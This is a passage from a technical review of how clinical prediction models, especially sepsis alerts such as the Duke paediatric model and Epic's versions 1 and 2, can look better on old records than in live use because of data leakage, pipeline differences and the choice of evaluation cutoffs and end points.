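Some late data make almost no difference to a model's measured performance. *TWICE* reports that 10.15% of the clinical notes in its data had a date earlier than the note's creation. Moving every note to the time when staff filed its first version and refitting a simpler comparison model changed that model's average AUROC across 44 prediction tasks from 0.8444 to 0.8434, no more than the difference between two fits of the same model. The error was probably harmless because the model received only each note's type, not its text. If the text had been included, the misdated notes could have revealed diagnoses.

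A single number can be a more serious leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Its developers excluded diagnosis codes because they could not verify the codes' timing. An audit then found that an earlier version had used the total length of each patient's intensive care stay as an input, along with age and sex. That length is unknown until the stay ends, and longer stays were associated with death. The developers removed the number and replaced all the earlier results.

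An auditor can find a column that holds the length of stay, but the same kind of information can enter a model without such a column. In *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe how this happened in a sepsis model their team built for children at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, and how they later found the fault.

The model was a neural network that reads a patient's record hour by hour and predicts whether sepsis will begin within six hours. The team trained it on 17,491 hospital visits, of which 464 (2.65%) involved sepsis. They cut each septic child's record when the child met the definition of sepsis, which was sensible because the later hours would have shown the treatment. They left the other children's records uncut.

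Septic children had stayed for an average of 459.6 hours, but the cut shortened their records to an average of 39.6 hours. The other children's records averaged 77.3 hours. The network required records of equal length, so the team set a maximum of 168 hours and padded shorter records with zeros. A septic child's record therefore usually contained more zeros than another child's.

The zeros affected the predictions through layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a set of numbers by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Here the average covered the whole record, including the zeros, so shorter records had a lower average. The rescaled value for any hour therefore depended on how many hours came after it.

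As a simplified example, suppose every real hour has the value 0.5 and every filler hour has the value 0. Normalisation turns each 0.5 into about 1.8 in a record with 40 real hours, but about 1.1 in a record with 77. Two children who looked identical at hour 5 would get different numbers for that hour because one record stopped at hour 40 and the other at hour 77. The network learned to associate short records with sepsis.

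Tang and colleagues then retrained the network without layer normalisation, keeping its other settings the same. The last column gives AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is almost identical to average precision.

| Model and data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, first test set | 0.936 | 0.440 |
| Original model, later period | 0.937 | 0.405 |
| Retrained without normalisation | 0.782 | 0.01 |

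An AUPRC of 0.01 means that nearly all alarms would be false, even though an AUROC of 0.782 might look usable. Random guessing would score higher, at 0.0265, if each visit counted once. But the retrained model ranked patients much better than chance, so the team probably calculated its AUPRC over individual hours, very few of which come just before sepsis. Layer normalisation can also help a network train, so the leak may not account for the whole drop.

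The later period in the table covered 6,545 visits from January 2021 to June 2022. The team prepared these records in the same way, cutting the septic ones at onset and giving the network each whole record at once, so the records contained the same leak and the AUROC hardly changed. Researchers often treat a test on later patients as strong evidence. Such a test does show whether a model copes with changes in patients or practice, but it doesn't expose a leak that is also in the later records.

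Live use removed the leak, because the hours after the prediction had not happened yet. It also gave the network a kind of record it had rarely received. One hour after arrival, each child's record has one real hour and 167 filler hours, and in the simplified calculation the 0.5 becomes about 13. Each new arrival would have resembled an extremely short record. When Tang and colleagues ran the model live, it raised an alarm for almost every emergency patient within the first hour. They had expected about 2 alarms a day and got about 30.

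A replay of old records could have exposed the fault with less effort. The whole-versus-stepwise check from Albu and colleagues compares only a model's inputs, so it might have missed the Duke leak, which arose inside the network. A researcher should also compare the scores. If the score for hour 5 changes when hours 6 to 40 are added to the record, the model is using data from after hour 5.

### Silent running

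Tang and colleagues found the fault through silent running, in which a model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the scores. Their model ran every 15 minutes for two months, covering more than 1,475 visits. It sent its alarms only to a private channel for the developers, so the alarms could not change patients' care or the outcomes the team would use to judge the model.

Running a model silently can reveal faults in either direction. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on old images but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in a silent trial. At the chosen threshold, the model labelled every kidney in the trial as obstructed.

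The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before scoring them brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model on both sets of images, it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. No later information had leaked into the original test, so even a perfect cutoff on information would not have prevented the failure.

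Faults like these can show up within days, because alarm counts and missing inputs can be checked before anyone knows the outcomes. Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. If sepsis was as common in the Duke silent trial as in the training data, the two months included only about 39 septic children. If the true sensitivity was 60%, an estimate from 39 children could be off by 15 percentage points.

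Silent running also has limits that adding patients would not fix. Staff never see the alarms, so it can't show whether they would act on them or start to ignore them. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should judge such tools by their effect on patients, which calls for randomised trials or careful causal analysis. A live model may also rely on clinicians' orders, which are in the record at the prediction time but may only show that somebody is already worried. A model can pass every check on timing and still be of no use before staff have recognised the problem, a distinction that *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* also makes.

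### Separating the data pipeline from the patients

When a model does worse in live use than on old records, the patients or their care may have changed, or the live system may supply different data from the research database. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to separate these two explanations.

One model estimates each day how likely each adult inpatient at the University of Michigan's hospital is to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. The team trained it on data from the hospital's research warehouse, a database that receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too slow for daily scores, so the team built a second pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021, they ran the model on data from this pipeline without showing clinicians the scores.

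After the year ended, they extracted the same patients' data again, this time from the warehouse. This gave them three sets of results for one unchanged model.

| Patients | Data source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research warehouse | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Research warehouse, extracted afterwards | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live pipeline | 0.767 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 in total from old records to live use. It rose by 0.005 between the first two rows, which use the same source for different patients, and fell by 0.016 between the last two, which use different sources for the same patients. The change of pipeline therefore accounted for the whole drop, and the new patients were, if anything, slightly easier to rank, even though the pandemic had changed much of the hospital's work. The live year had only 188 infections, and the 95% interval for the total drop ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so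 chance could explain it and the method is more useful than the particular figures.

Ötles and colleagues then replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version, using data from the first half of the year. Swapping in the medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group changed it by more than 0.005. Medication data change after staff first enter them because doctors cancel orders or alter the start and end dates, and the warehouse keeps the revised version. Even the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. A model trained on warehouse data learns from the revised entries but has to make live predictions from the original ones. The team therefore replaced medication orders with records of doses given, which arrive later but change less.

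Some of the 0.016 came from faults in the live system, which need a different remedy. For example, the two pipelines processed patients' locations differently, which the team could fix by using the same code for both. The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. When a model scores inpatients daily, a missed score can be made up the next day, but a triage score has to be ready when the patient arrives. If the tool in the invented cohort failed for the same share of arrivals, about 8 of the 300 ill patients would get no score, and sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 58%.

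The AUROC also did not reflect a drop in positive predictive value that staff would have noticed. At a fixed threshold, this value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, although the infection was slightly more common in the live year. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose from 0.163 to 0.189, mostly because of the change in patients. Since more than 99% of patients never had the infection, a higher Brier score means that predicted risks were generally higher. More uninfected patients would then have crossed the threshold, even though the ranking was almost as good as before.

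Few silent trials include this second extraction, which makes their results harder to interpret. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent trial from May to July 2025, in which a system searched 884 clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The system did worse than it had on old records, and the paper attributes this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. That is plausible, but the lower score could also reflect a difference in the data the system was given.

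Other live tests change the model as well as the setting. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicts death after surgery had an AUROC of 0.874 on live data, against 0.925 for the original. The live version used 32 inputs instead of 58, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of going live. Live performance seems respectable in some cases. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025), a model that predicts whether a genetic test will find a harmful mutation had a live AUROC of 0.77 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.87), close to the 0.78 of the haematologists who had ordered the tests.

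Readers should also check which data a paper's results come from. At Amsterdam's university hospital, a model scores every cardiology outpatient each morning without influencing care. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* reports results only from past records, not from these daily scores.

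## The Epic sepsis model measured at three cutoffs

The Duke sepsis model did well on old records because it received information that no live system would have had. Even when a model gets every input on time, it can look far better in a test than it is on a ward if the test counts warnings that came too late to help as successes. The best-documented example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software.

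Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. The early symptoms are vague, so clinicians often struggle to tell which patients with an infection will get much worse.

Epic released its model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes during a hospital stay. The University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6 or more, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Unlike a triage score, which is calculated once, the model produces 72 scores a day for each patient, so a tester has to decide which ones to evaluate.

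### The first Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). These counts imply 843 true alarms and 6,128 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 12% and a specificity of 83%. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported.

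Staff were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the threshold was too low for ordinary physicians and nurses, and that each hospital has to choose its own. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and no choice of threshold changes the AUROC. Epic also argued that the tool is meant to catch cases like the 183, which staff might otherwise have missed. That is a fair description of a sepsis alert's purpose, but it implies that the other 660 true alarms are weak evidence that the tool is useful.

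Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to how each side defined and timed sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes alone, imprecise. Billing codes don't record when sepsis began, so a test based on them has no obvious point at which to stop counting alerts. An alert on day 6 could be counted as a prediction of sepsis that began on day 2.

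### Counting the same scores up to three different moments

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the cutoff for counting scores matters. They used 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The hospital's system had calculated the scores during care, so the model could not have used later information. The researchers varied only which of these scores they included in the evaluation.

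For each hospitalisation, the researchers took the highest score before a cutoff and checked whether it had reached 6. The latest cutoff was discharge, which they included as an upper bound on performance. The second was the moment the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, under either a public health definition or the one Medicare uses to grade hospitals. The Medicare definition requires two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The earliest cutoff was either that moment or the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis, whichever came first. These orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when the body is under severe stress.

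| Scores that count | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Scores before the criteria and before the first order | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

Septic patients stayed in the hospital for a median of 225 hours after meeting the criteria, long enough for 675 more scores. If scores are counted until discharge, a single 6 during that time makes the case a success. Subtracting the rows shows that the model first reached the alert threshold before any order in 20% of septic patients, between the first order and meeting the criteria in 18%, and only after meeting the criteria in 41%. It never reached the threshold in the remaining 21%.

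Kamran and colleagues do not report specificity, but their other figures imply that it stayed close to 80% at all three cutoffs. At the earliest cutoff, the model flagged about a fifth of the patients with sepsis and about a fifth of those without it, which is no better than choosing a fifth of all patients at random. The positive predictive value was also no better than chance, at 5%, the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis. The 0.47 may be partly an artefact of unequal time windows, but a model that scored 0.5 would be no more useful to a hospital.

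A model with these sensitivities and a specificity of 80% would flag 237, 114 or 60 of the 300 ill patients in the invented cohort, depending on the cutoff. It would also raise about 1,940 false alarms at each cutoff.

The University of Michigan's news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* described the AUROC of 0.87 as the model correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. That sounds like sensitivity, which was 79%. The release's lowest figure, 53%, is the AUROC when scores are counted only until a blood culture is ordered. The AUROC falls to 0.47 when any of the four kinds of order ends the counting.

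### Why an order counts as a sign of suspicion

Kamran and colleagues were concerned that an alert for possible sepsis adds little new information if a clinician has already ordered the tests or drugs for it. They were not looking for data recorded after the prediction, since an order is a fair input once it is on file.

Suppose a physician examines a feverish patient at 14:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so the score rises from 4 to 8 at 14:20. At 14:45, lab results show that the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model gave a warning 25 minutes early if the test includes scores up to 14:45, but it missed the case if the test includes only scores from before the first order, because the score was still 4 when the physician acted.

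This sequence was usual at Michigan. In 3,193 of the 3,766 sepsis cases (84.8%), clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. The median order for antibiotics came 55 minutes before the criteria were met, for a blood culture 46 minutes and for lactate 43 minutes. Medicare's quality rules reward hospitals for treating early, so American clinicians have a reason not to wait until a patient meets the formal definition.

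The AUROC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.61 for scores before any order for fluids, close to the 0.62 at the criteria cutoff, but 0.53 for scores before a blood culture. Clinicians may order fluids for many reasons, but they usually order a blood culture because they suspect a serious infection. The model did worst when scores after a blood culture were excluded, as one would expect if it was relying on clinicians' suspicion. But cultures also tend to come earlier than fluids, which makes prediction harder for any model.

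A survey supports the idea that formal onset comes too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using written cases based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8) before the patient met Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research. An alert timed to Sepsis-3 could therefore prompt treatment hours after most clinicians would want to begin.

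The survey supports the direction of the Michigan finding, but its seven hours can't be compared directly with Michigan's 55 minutes. The definitions differ, and the survey asked clinicians what they would do in cases described on paper, where the relevant facts are already gathered in one place. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey also doesn't measure how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated.

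Removing orders from a model's inputs would still leave some information about the clinician's suspicion, because a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Developers often fill in missing results with a code such as −1. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that a column coded this way fully reveals whether somebody ordered the test, since −1 appears exactly when nobody did.

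They also prove that no analysis of a single dataset can separate the predictive value of the lactate level from that of the order for the test, if the decision to order depends on the level. Suppose staff test 200 of 1,000 patients, and the tested patients do much worse than the rest. If the 800 untested patients all had normal lactate, the level itself may explain the difference. If 150 of them had high lactate and recovered anyway, the level is a poorer guide and the staff's judgement explains more. The record is the same in both cases. Measurements that staff take from every patient avoid this problem, which is a reason to build triage scores on vital signs.

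### The case against stopping at the first order

An early cutoff gives the model less data, whether or not it relies on clinicians. At Michigan, the median septic patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on file when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of suspicion. This difference in data must explain some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47.

Kamran and colleagues tried to measure how much by building a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders.

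| Model | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The comparison model did not use information about orders, so its fall of 0.09 shows roughly how much harder early prediction is. The Epic model's additional fall of 0.06 suggests that it did depend on what clinicians had ordered. This split is approximate because AUROC differences don't add up exactly and nursing scores may also reflect a nurse's worry. On these figures, the earlier timing accounts for more of the Epic model's drop than the orders do. The popular account that the model was simply copying doctors omits the effect of timing.

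The researchers also divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders were on file when treatment began. In every group, the Epic model did worse before the first order than before the criteria were met, but the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. This again fits a mixture of the two causes.

An order also doesn't always mean that a clinician suspects sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47.1% of septic patients, and clinicians may order it for other reasons. Among septic patients who received antibiotics, a quarter had them ordered more than 11 hours before meeting the criteria. Some of those antibiotics were probably meant to treat an infection that had not yet become sepsis, or to prevent one after surgery. Because the analysis stops at the earliest of the four orders, a single routine order can exclude hours of scores recorded before anyone suspected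 sepsis. When that happens, the cutoff is too strict, and 20% understates how many patients the model flagged before clinicians suspected sepsis.

A score that confirms a suspicion may still help. For example, a nurse may send a lactate test while the physician is busy elsewhere, and an alert could speed up the decision to treat. Kamran and colleagues' results are partial evidence against this. When they counted scores until somebody ordered antibiotics or fluids, which included scores after a test but before treatment, the AUROC was still only 0.55.

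Epic cited this kind of benefit in its reply. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. Both sides could be right, because an alert that gives clinicians no new information may still work as a reminder, an effect that a test on stored scores can't detect.

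The 44% is weak evidence, however. It comes from comparing periods before and after the alerts began, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study identified its patients by billing codes. If alerts lead staff to recognise and code milder cases, the death rate among coded patients falls even if the alerts save no lives. Suppose 20 of 100 coded patients die before the alerts. Afterwards, 20 of 100 similar patients still die, but staff also code 50 mild cases, one of whom dies. The death rate drops from 20% to 14% and the odds of death fall by about 35%.

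The patients who matter most for this argument are the 573 at Michigan whose clinicians had placed none of the four orders by the time the patients met the criteria. For them, the two earlier cutoffs fall at the same moment, and any earlier warning would have given clinicians new information. Sensitivity in this group alone would be a more direct measure of what the tool could add than any row of the table.

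### The second version

These Michigan results describe version 1 of the model, which Epic has since replaced. Version 2, from 2022, is a tree-based model similar to XGBoost, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* quotes the company as saying that hospitals using the update had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

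Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, including Michigan. They stopped the count either when the patient met Sepsis-3 or at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier. They set each site's threshold to give 60% sensitivity.

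| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Septic patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

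For version 2, using the earlier cutoff lowers the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in 2018–2020. Differences between the studies explain some of this, because Wong and colleagues included emergency visits that ended the same day, which are mostly easy cases to rank. But they also ran version 1 on the same visits. Its AUROC before Sepsis-3 was between 0.65 and 0.84, and it fell more than version 2's when only scores from before the first order were used. The change of patients therefore doesn't fully explain version 2's better performance.

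The last column of the table is a reason for caution, especially about the first hour in an emergency department. Epic advises against using the score in that hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the hour and had no blood count. A hospital would get no usable warning for these patients, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some may have been septic on arrival, too early for any model to predict it, but triage staff still had to sort them.

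The four sites also needed very different thresholds to reach 60% sensitivity, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Performance was lowest at the two sites that consisted only of a specialist referral hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes an analysis of nine hospitals that found a similar pattern for version 1, which did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions were more common. Michigan may have been a hard place to test either version.

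Clinicians at these four sites could see version 2's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 counts as evidence of infection. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its alerts, for 198,494 visits in 2024 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. They tested it against three definitions of sepsis and then applied Kamran and colleagues' method.

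Dutta and colleagues report no meaningful loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. This was almost inevitable for two of the definitions, Sepsis-3 and the public health one. They dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so scores before onset already came before those orders, and removing later scores could change almost nothing. The public health definition dates onset in much the same way. Medicare's definition instead dates sepsis from vital signs and organ failure, so it allows a real test. Under that definition, the AUROC fell only slightly from 0.94, which is better evidence for version 2.

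The Sepsis-3 onset time does not depend on lactate orders. Stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised average precision from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had only lost useful information, both measures should have fallen. More likely, the restriction left a sicker group of patients, in which sepsis was more common and harder to pick out. The lower AUROC therefore doesn't establish how much version 2 still relies on the clinical suspicion that prompts a lactate test.

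The choice of patients had an equally large effect, even when the cutoff stayed the same. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits, 68.1% of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms and missed cases in the admitted group, the model flagged 35.7% of patients, identified 69.4% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 19.5%.

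All these figures use the highest score in a stay, but clinicians see the scores one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 ran silently and without local retraining. Judged by the highest score in each stay, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for every true one. The researchers then tested, for each hour separately, whether the highest score in the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one.

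Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and got 0.84. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. The averaging probably matters too, because 72.4% of the sepsis cases near Boston began within 12 hours of arrival. When a test pools all hours, a model's result improves if it gives higher scores early in the stay, when everyone's risk is higher. Averaging the results from separate hours removes that advantage and measures only how well the model picks out the right patients within each hour.

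Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, so their alerts were muted during the hours when a warning would have been correct.

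## The Berlin intensive care study and when to stop the clock for patients who stay well

A model that recalculates its score every hour produces a series of scores for each patient. When a patient develops sepsis, a tester can stop the series at onset, because later scores no longer predict it. A patient who stays well has no onset, so the tester has to choose a stopping point. Stopping at discharge means comparing septic patients just before onset with other patients just before they went home. The two groups may also have series of very different lengths.

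Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They tested a neural network that estimates, every hour, the risk that sepsis will begin within six hours. It had been trained on MIMIC's intensive care records from Boston, and they ran it without retraining on 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at Berlin's Charité hospital from 2012 to 2021. Sepsis developed in 4,134 of these stays (10.3%). The researchers cut off each stay's record at seven days and excluded patients who became septic within four hours of admission.

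### Three ways to evaluate the same scores

In the formulas below, f(t) is the model's score at hour t, based on all data up to then. T is the end point, which is the onset of sepsis for a septic patient and a time the tester chooses for a control (a patient without sepsis). The horizon, h, is how far ahead the model is supposed to predict, which is six hours here.

| Method | Scores used | Scores that should be high |
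|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | f(T − h) | The one score of each septic patient |
| Highest-score | The maximum of f(t) over all hours t before T | The one maximum of each septic patient |
| Hourly | f(t) for every hour t before T | A septic patient's scores with T − t ≤ h |

If a patient's sepsis begins at hour 40, fixed-time scoring uses only the score from hour 34. Highest-score evaluation uses the highest of the 39 scores before onset. Hourly scoring uses all 39, which should be low in hours 1 to 33 and high in hours 34 to 39. Do and colleagues weighted the hourly scores so that each patient counted equally, however long the stay.

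Fixed-time scoring can show how far ahead a model detects sepsis, but no hospital could use a model this way because nobody knows T in advance. A patient's highest score determines whether they would ever have set off an alarm at a given threshold. Hourly scoring tests whether a high score now means that sepsis is close.

### Borrowing an end point from a septic patient

Do and colleagues tried two end points for controls. The first was the last hour of available data, at discharge or after seven days. For the second, called onset matching, they randomly paired each control with a septic patient whose onset came no later than the control's last hour, and ended the control's series at the hour of that patient's onset, counted from admission. If a control stayed 72 hours and the paired patient became septic at hour 40, the control's series also stopped at hour 40.

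*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes a model that predicts cardiac arrest from clinical notes, but its formula for matching controls to patients who had an arrest contains a small error. For patients who had an arrest, the model may read notes written up to six hours before it. For a control, the formula uses the matched patient's full time to arrest, without subtracting the six hours. If the arrest came at 40 hours, that patient contributes 34 hours of notes and the control contributes 40, so a model could learn that a longer record means a healthier patient. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) warns against this shortcut and samples prediction times so that the time since admission has a similar distribution in both groups.

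Random pairing also tends to make the controls' series too short. Suppose half of the septic patients fall ill at hour 12 and half at hour 60, while half of the controls stay 24 hours and half stay 72. The controls who stay 24 hours can only be given hour 12 as their end point, while those who stay 72 hours are given hour 12 or hour 60 equally often. The average end point is then 24 hours for controls and 36 for septic patients, even though the tester matched every control.

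### Why matching raises one result and lowers another

Without matched end points, the model's AUROC in Berlin was 0.67 with hourly scoring and 0.61 with fixed-time scoring. Using the highest score gave a result close to the hourly one. On held-out patients from the US data, hourly scoring gave 0.84. Matching the end points changed these results.

| Method | Change in AUROC, US data | Change in AUROC, Berlin |
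|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | −0.14 | Little change |
| Highest-score | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Hourly | −0.06 | Little change |

In fixed-time scoring without matching, a control's only score comes six hours before the end of the data, when most patients are stable and nearly ready to leave. A model can easily tell them from patients who are about to become septic. Matching moves the control's score to an earlier hour, when the patient is usually sicker, so the two groups are harder to tell apart.

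The same effect can be very large. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a simple model 24 hours before each patient's death or discharge, and it predicted death with an AUROC of 0.963. Their model for low blood potassium reached 0.897 when trained and tested 12 hours before each potassium test. A model trained this way reached only 0.740 when it had to make predictions every 12 hours from admission, as it would on a ward. Scoring controls at a random moment does not solve the problem if septic patients are still scored at onset. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, which describes a French sepsis score, used that design and acknowledges that it favoured the model.

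With highest-score evaluation, the AUROC moves in the other direction because matching removes hours from the end of a control's series. This can lower the control's highest score but can't raise it. The septic patients' scores don't change, so the AUROC can only rise or stay the same.

That makes the gain of 0.08 in Berlin harder to interpret. Do and colleagues attribute it to controls tending to stay longer, which gives them more chances of a high score. Controls did stay longer in the US data, with a median of 1.7 days against 0.8 for septic patients, but their stays were shorter in Berlin, with a median of 1.0 day against 2.0. The explanation could still hold in Berlin, since a septic patient's series stops at onset rather than at the end of the stay. But matching would have raised the AUROC even if the unmatched comparison had been fair, and some of the 0.08 may come from series that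 the pairing rule made too short.

In an apparent contradiction with the study's other results, matching lowered the AUROC on the US data when Do and colleagues took the highest score only from a set number of hours before the end point. They attribute this to the exclusion of patients whose stays were shorter than that period. The definition suggests another reason, which is that matching doesn't change the period's length and only moves it away from discharge, as it does in fixed-time scoring.

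The choice of end point can change which model looks better. The neural network beat logistic regression in all the main comparisons except fixed-time scoring in Berlin without matching, where logistic regression did better.

None of these choices makes up for the fall in hourly AUROC from 0.84 in the US data to 0.67 in Berlin. Some of that fall may come from the reference standard, because the Berlin data had no culture results and Do and colleagues had to infer suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

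### How longer stays produce more false alarms

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one false alarm during a stay of n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 21% over 24 hours and 70% over 120 hours. If one false alarm is enough to count a patient as a false positive, the model's specificity is 79% for patients who stay one day and 30% for those who stay five, even though its hourly false alarm rate is the same for both groups.

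In the invented cohort, 7,500 of the 10,000 arrivals went home and 2,200 stayed without having the outcome. Suppose an hourly model with this 1% error rate scores the first group for 5 hours and the second for 120. It raises a false alarm for about 368 of those who went home and 1,541 of those who stayed, which gives a specificity of 80%. If the tester stops counting at 5 hours for everyone, about 475 patients have a false alarm and specificity rises to 95%.

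The effect on AUROC is simple to calculate for a useless model whose scores are random and independent. If a septic patient has n scores and a control has m, the highest of all n + m scores is equally likely to be any of them, so the septic patient has the higher maximum with probability n / (n + m). With equal numbers of scores, this is 0.5, as expected for a useless model. With 24 scores for the septic patient and 120 for the control, it is 0.17.

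Real scores change slowly, so an extra hour raises the highest score much less than a fresh random draw would. It still tends to raise it, though, and this can favour the model as well as harm it. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the 8 hours before onset for septic patients and from the whole visit for everyone else. The Epic model's second version updates every 15 minutes, so a septic patient could have up to 32 scores in those 8 hours. The median visit without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, enough for about 19 scores. Tuttle and colleagues list these short visits among the reasons their AUROC of 0.86 is probably too high.

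### Unequal windows and the Epic model's 0.47

Window length also affects the AUROC of 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for Epic's first sepsis model when they used each patient's highest score before the first order. The median septic patient met the sepsis criteria 5 hours after admission, enough time for about 15 scores, and the first order usually came earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, enough for about 258 scores.

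Kamran and colleagues do not state where they ended the series for patients without sepsis. Their results suggest that it ran until discharge at every cutoff, because specificity stayed close to 80% each time. If an earlier cutoff had also shortened the series for these patients, fewer of them would have reached the alert threshold and specificity would probably have risen.

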